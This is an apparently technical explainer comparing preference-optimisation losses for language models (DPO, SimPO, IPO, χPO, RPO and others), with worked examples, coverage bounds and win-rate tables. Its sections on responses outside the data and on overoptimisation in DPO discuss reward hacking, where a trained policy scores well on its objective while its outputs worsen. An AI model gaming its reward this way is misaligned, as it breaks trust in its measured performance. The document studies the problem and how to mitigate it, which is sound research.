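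DPO's users also have to search for the right β, even though it has a clear meaning. The objective predicts that a better reference policy calls for a larger β, but not how much larger. When Liu, Liu and Cohan switched to a stronger Mistral reference, the best β was a hundred times larger.

### Bounds from limited data

A policy trained on n preference pairs will usually fall short of the best one. Theorists bound the shortfall in terms of coverage, which measures how well the data represent a policy's responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy's coverage coefficient as the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses, assuming that π_ref also generated the responses people compared.

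A higher coefficient means poorer coverage. In the three-response example, it is 1 for the reference policy, 1.43 for DPO's optimum, and 10 for a policy that always answers A, which the reference policy produces a tenth of the time.

The argument for a bound has three steps:

1. Fitting n pairs by maximum likelihood produces an implicit reward that is accurate, up to a constant, on responses from π_ref. The mean squared error shrinks roughly as 1/n.
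2. On another policy's responses the average error can be larger, by up to about the square root of that policy's coverage coefficient.
3. The trained policy is optimal for its own implicit reward under the stated objective. Its shortfall against any comparison policy therefore cannot exceed the reward errors on the two policies' responses plus the effect of the regulariser.

This bound depends on the trained policy's coverage, which is unknown before training. A guarantee for DPO therefore has to allow for the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

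The argument does not require a reference policy inside the loss. If γ is zero and the model can express the true reward differences, maximum likelihood recovers them for SimPO too, and the trained policy is optimal for its implicit reward under the objective with the brevity bonus. A bound of the same kind therefore holds, but it is weak because, at β = 2, the entropy bonus can offset a reward advantage of about 17 for sensible text over random text.

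The argument fails at its first step because the margin distorts the fitted reward differences, and collecting more pairs does not correct this. Meng and colleagues give no bound.

### Responses outside the data

An objective matters most for responses that nobody compared, because the data contain no evidence about them. Under KL-regularised RL, we can predict that a response will stay rare if the reference policy seldom produces it and its reward is ordinary. SimPO's loss supports no such prediction. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but warn that SimPO "could potentially lead to reward hacking without explicit regularization against the reference model". Reward hacking, also called overoptimisation, would not show up in the training loss.

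In theory, this is the most serious thing SimPO lacks. Whether it is serious in practice depends on whether DPO's explicit regularisation has the effect the objective implies, and there is good evidence that it often does not.

### When every pair has one label

Azar and others criticised DPO early on for a flaw that Hu, He and Wipf also describe, and proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as a remedy. With one label per pair, DPO's loss drives the rejected response's probability to zero whatever the value of β, because unanimous preferences imply an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs any finite KL penalty.

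IPO replaces the reward with a probability. As Chen, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, it maximises

E[ P(y preferred to y′) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where the policy generates y, and y′ comes from the distribution μ that supplied the responses for comparison. A probability cannot exceed one, so the penalty keeps its force. The corresponding loss for a pair is

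( log[ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − log[ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] − 1/(2β) )².

IPO's loss is zero at a finite gap between the preferred and rejected responses' log-ratios (policy to reference), and it rises if the gap widens further. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2, and everyone prefers A. The policy that minimises DPO's loss never answers B, whereas the one that minimises IPO's loss answers A 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1.

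SimPO is open to the same criticism, since its logistic loss also keeps falling as the gap grows. But IPO, which repairs the flaw, has not produced better models. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, IPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings, for example 35.6% against 40.3% with Llama-3-Instruct. Training that stops after one pass over the data never reaches the infinite gap, so the flaw may do less harm in practice than in theory.

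### The sampling distribution as part of the objective

IPO's objective contains the sampling distribution μ, so the optimal policy depends on which responses people compared. Chen and colleagues prove that under any fixed sampling distribution, IPO can fail to give the highest probability to a response that beats every other one in pairwise comparisons.

Suppose that 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. With a uniform reference and uniform sampling, A wins 50.7% of its comparisons on average (counting a comparison with itself as half a win), and B wins 66.3%. IPO therefore makes B the most probable response, although a majority prefers A to B. If 98% of the sampled responses were A, the averages would be 50.0% for A and 49.5% for B, and IPO would make A the most probable. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats every other, some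 sampling distribution makes it the most probable, but choosing that distribution requires knowing the preferences.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, IPO ranks responses correctly for every sampling distribution, but the gaps between them still depend on sampling. Chen and colleagues show that, under further conditions, sampling good responses more often widens these gaps, so the policy concentrates on fewer answers. With unlimited data, SimPO's optimum under Bradley-Terry also depends on sampling, because of the margin, while DPO's does not. In this respect SimPO resembles IPO, whose objective is fully stated.

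### Overoptimisation in DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak for its intended purpose. One of their examples has four responses, here called S, G, B and F. The reference policy produces S 50% of the time, F 40%, and G and B 5% each. The true rewards are 0.5 for S, 1 for G, and 0 for B and F. People compare ten pairs drawn from the reference policy.

About 12% of the time, neither G nor B appears in any of the pairs. Suppose also that the learner is choosing between just two reward functions, the true one and one with G and B swapped. Both then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The table shows what happens if it does.

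| Policy | S | G | B | F | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 6% | under 0.1% | 94% | under 0.1% | 0.03 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 72% | 0.2% | 26% | 1.6% | 0.36 |

DPO puts nearly all its probability on B, a response that nobody has judged. Both responses in the data become less likely, so this is also likelihood displacement. A larger β protects DPO from this error, and its true reward here peaks at about 0.335 when β is near 0.55. But a larger β would also limit what DPO could gain from a reward function it had learned correctly.

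The last row belongs to χPO, the method that Huang, Zhan and colleagues propose. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in DPO's loss with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref),

and limits how large the difference between two scores can become. The extra term corresponds to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which is half of the coverage coefficient minus one. The KL penalty remains, mainly because the derivation needs it.

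χPO's penalty discourages large departures from the reference policy much more strongly than the KL penalty does. If rewards span a range of 1 and β is 0.1, KL-regularised RL can multiply a response's reference probability by up to about e^10, or 22,000. Under χPO the limit is about 11. Reward errors on the trained policy's responses grow with that policy's coverage coefficient, so penalising that coefficient cancels the unknown term in the bound and leaves only a dependence on the comparison policy's coverage. In a harder version of the example, DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n with constant probability, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n.

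They also trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR, the setting where SimPO overoptimised when the learning rate was too high. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline. The win rates are averages over three seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
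| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At β = 0.05, a standard value, DPO lost almost 18 points between the first training pass and the fourth. The objective and the reference policy stayed the same, and the longer training only fitted the loss more closely. The KL penalty therefore did not prevent overoptimisation. χPO declined far less, although it too lost 8.5 points by the fourth pass at the same β.

χPO's theorem should not be read as a numerical promise. The bound contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. If people prefer the best response to the worst by 1,000 to 1, R is 6.9 and the factor is a million. The number of pairs enters under a square root, so the bound becomes informative only at around a trillion pairs. Huang, Zhan and colleagues say that this dependence is intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

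Coverage coefficients for text are also very large. If a policy makes each token of its 200-token responses 5% more probable than the reference does, its coefficient is about 17,000. The theory is therefore more useful for choosing a penalty than for deciding how much data to collect.

Reference-free methods cannot use this penalty unchanged, because coverage compares the policy with the source of the data. An entropy bonus cannot replace it, because it does not distinguish a response that appears a thousand times in the data from an equally probable one that never appears.

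### What an SFT term can guarantee

The SFT terms in CPO and ORPO do pull the policy towards the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that such a term can come with a guarantee. They set the policy against an adversary that looks for a reward function that fits the preference data but gives the policy a low score relative to a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. A policy that does well against this adversary cannot be relying on high rewards that are unsupported by the data.

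As stated, the problem is hard to solve, because the adversary responds to each policy. Suppose instead that the adversary moves first. The best policy for a reward r is then the KL-regularised optimum π_r, and its objective value is β log Z(x). Subtracting the reward of a baseline response y leaves

β log Z(x) − r(x,y) = −β log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

Since π_ref is fixed, the part that training can change is −β log π_r(y|x), an ordinary SFT loss on the baseline response. The adversary's other aim, fitting the preferences, gives the DPO loss. Adding the two losses gives Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). Its shortfall against a comparison policy provably shrinks roughly as 1/√n, provided that the data cover that policy, though they may cover other policies poorly.

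The proof requires that the order of moves makes no difference, which holds if the set of possible reward functions is convex or nearly so. In a convex set, the average of any two members is also a member. Huang, Zhan and colleagues call this condition unrealistic for language models, and prove that the guarantee can fail without it.

In their four-response example, G and B are equally likely under the reference policy, so an SFT loss on the reference policy's responses has the same value for both reward functions and cannot help choose between them. If the learner could also use the average of the two functions, the SFT loss would be lower for that average. G, B and S would then all have a reward of 0.5, and the policy would gain no reward by choosing B over G or S.

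In the experiments, RPO modestly raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, from DPO's 21.2% to 23.3% for a model based on Mistral-7B and from 15.4% to 15.5% for one based on Gemma-7B. It also kept the likelihood of preferred responses clearly higher than DPO did.

Liu, Lu and colleagues mention that ORPO has a similar SFT component, but their theorem covers a loss that contains π_ref. CPO's full loss has the same form with a uniform reference policy, so the theorem can be adapted to it for a finite set of responses, but the resulting bound is very loose. It includes the comparison policy's KL divergence from the reference, divided by √n, where n is the number of preference pairs. For 100-token responses, a fluent policy that chooses evenly among ten sensible tokens at each position has a divergence of 852 from the uniform distribution. With 60,000 pairs, this adds 3.5 to the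 bound, and a reward difference of that size corresponds to a preference of 33 to 1. The theorem also requires an SFT weight that shrinks as the dataset grows, whereas Meng and colleagues ran CPO with a fixed weight of 1.

The adversarial argument fits ORPO less well. For one-token responses, ORPO's comparison term has an RL objective, and repeating the argument with that objective gives a regulariser equal to −log π(y_w|x) plus the sum of −log(1 − π(y|x)) over every other possible response y. ORPO includes only the first term. For longer responses, it uses length-normalised likelihoods, to which this derivation does not apply.

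SimPO has no SFT term, but the same calculation shows which one would suit it. Without a margin, the regulariser for a baseline response y is

−(β/|y|) log π(y|x) + β E[1/n],

where n is the length of the policy's own responses. The second part is at most β/100 if every response has at least 100 tokens, so a length-normalised SFT loss is a close approximation. A guarantee would still need its own proof and some form of convexity. Even so, this is a practical benefit of knowing the objective, because it turns the choice of an extra term from guesswork into a calculation.

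### A known reward and exact gradients

Training can go wrong even when the objective and the reward are both correct. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies online RL in which the learner knows the true reward and follows the exact gradient. It measures response coverage, the expected number of samples a model needs to produce an optimal response, averaged over prompts, so lower values are better.

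In one constructed problem with a single prompt, the starting model needs at most six samples on average to produce the optimal response. Basic policy-gradient training then makes that response exponentially rare, even while the expected reward rises. The gradient almost vanishes, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy reach the optimum also lets the optimal response nearly disappear on the way.

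Their remedy is to reset the reference policy to the latest policy periodically. Each round can then use a strong penalty, because the policy needs to improve only a little before the next reset. They prove that this works efficiently for simplified models in which training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features.

Chen and colleagues are more cautious about moving references. They study repeated rounds of preference training in which the latest policy influences both the next reference and the next set of responses. Under some settings the policy oscillates when preferences are cyclic, and under others it collapses onto a few answers. This is compatible with the result of Huang, Jiang and colleagues because they assume a fixed reward, whereas IPO rewards a response for being preferred to those in the sampling distribution, so the target moves with the policy.

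Neither result applies directly to SimPO's single pass over fixed data. But both are evidence that a reference policy in the objective is not a safeguard by itself, because its effect depends on how training uses it.

### What to derive and what to measure

Some questions about a preference-trained model can only be answered by knowing its objective. They include what the loss would converge to with more data, whether a change to the loss alters that target or only the speed of training, and which extra term would make the policy cautious about unseen responses. For SimPO, the margin γ is more of an obstacle to answering them than the missing reference model. Setting γ to zero would remove that obstacle, but both Mistral models scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 without the margin, so someone who mainly wants a good chat model may prefer to keep it.

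Coverage is a property of the data and the policy, whatever the loss. A SimPO user who kept the starting model can sample responses from the trained model and measure how far the two models diverge on them. This check takes some computation after training but doesn't require a reference policy during training. It would also detect strange text that the divergence reported by Meng and colleagues can miss.

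In overoptimisation, a model keeps improving on the training objective while its outputs get worse, so detecting it requires a judge outside the training loop. This is as true for DPO as for SimPO. A model that gets worse with further training, as DPO's did on TL;DR, should be stopped earlier, but deriving the loss from an RL objective does not determine when.
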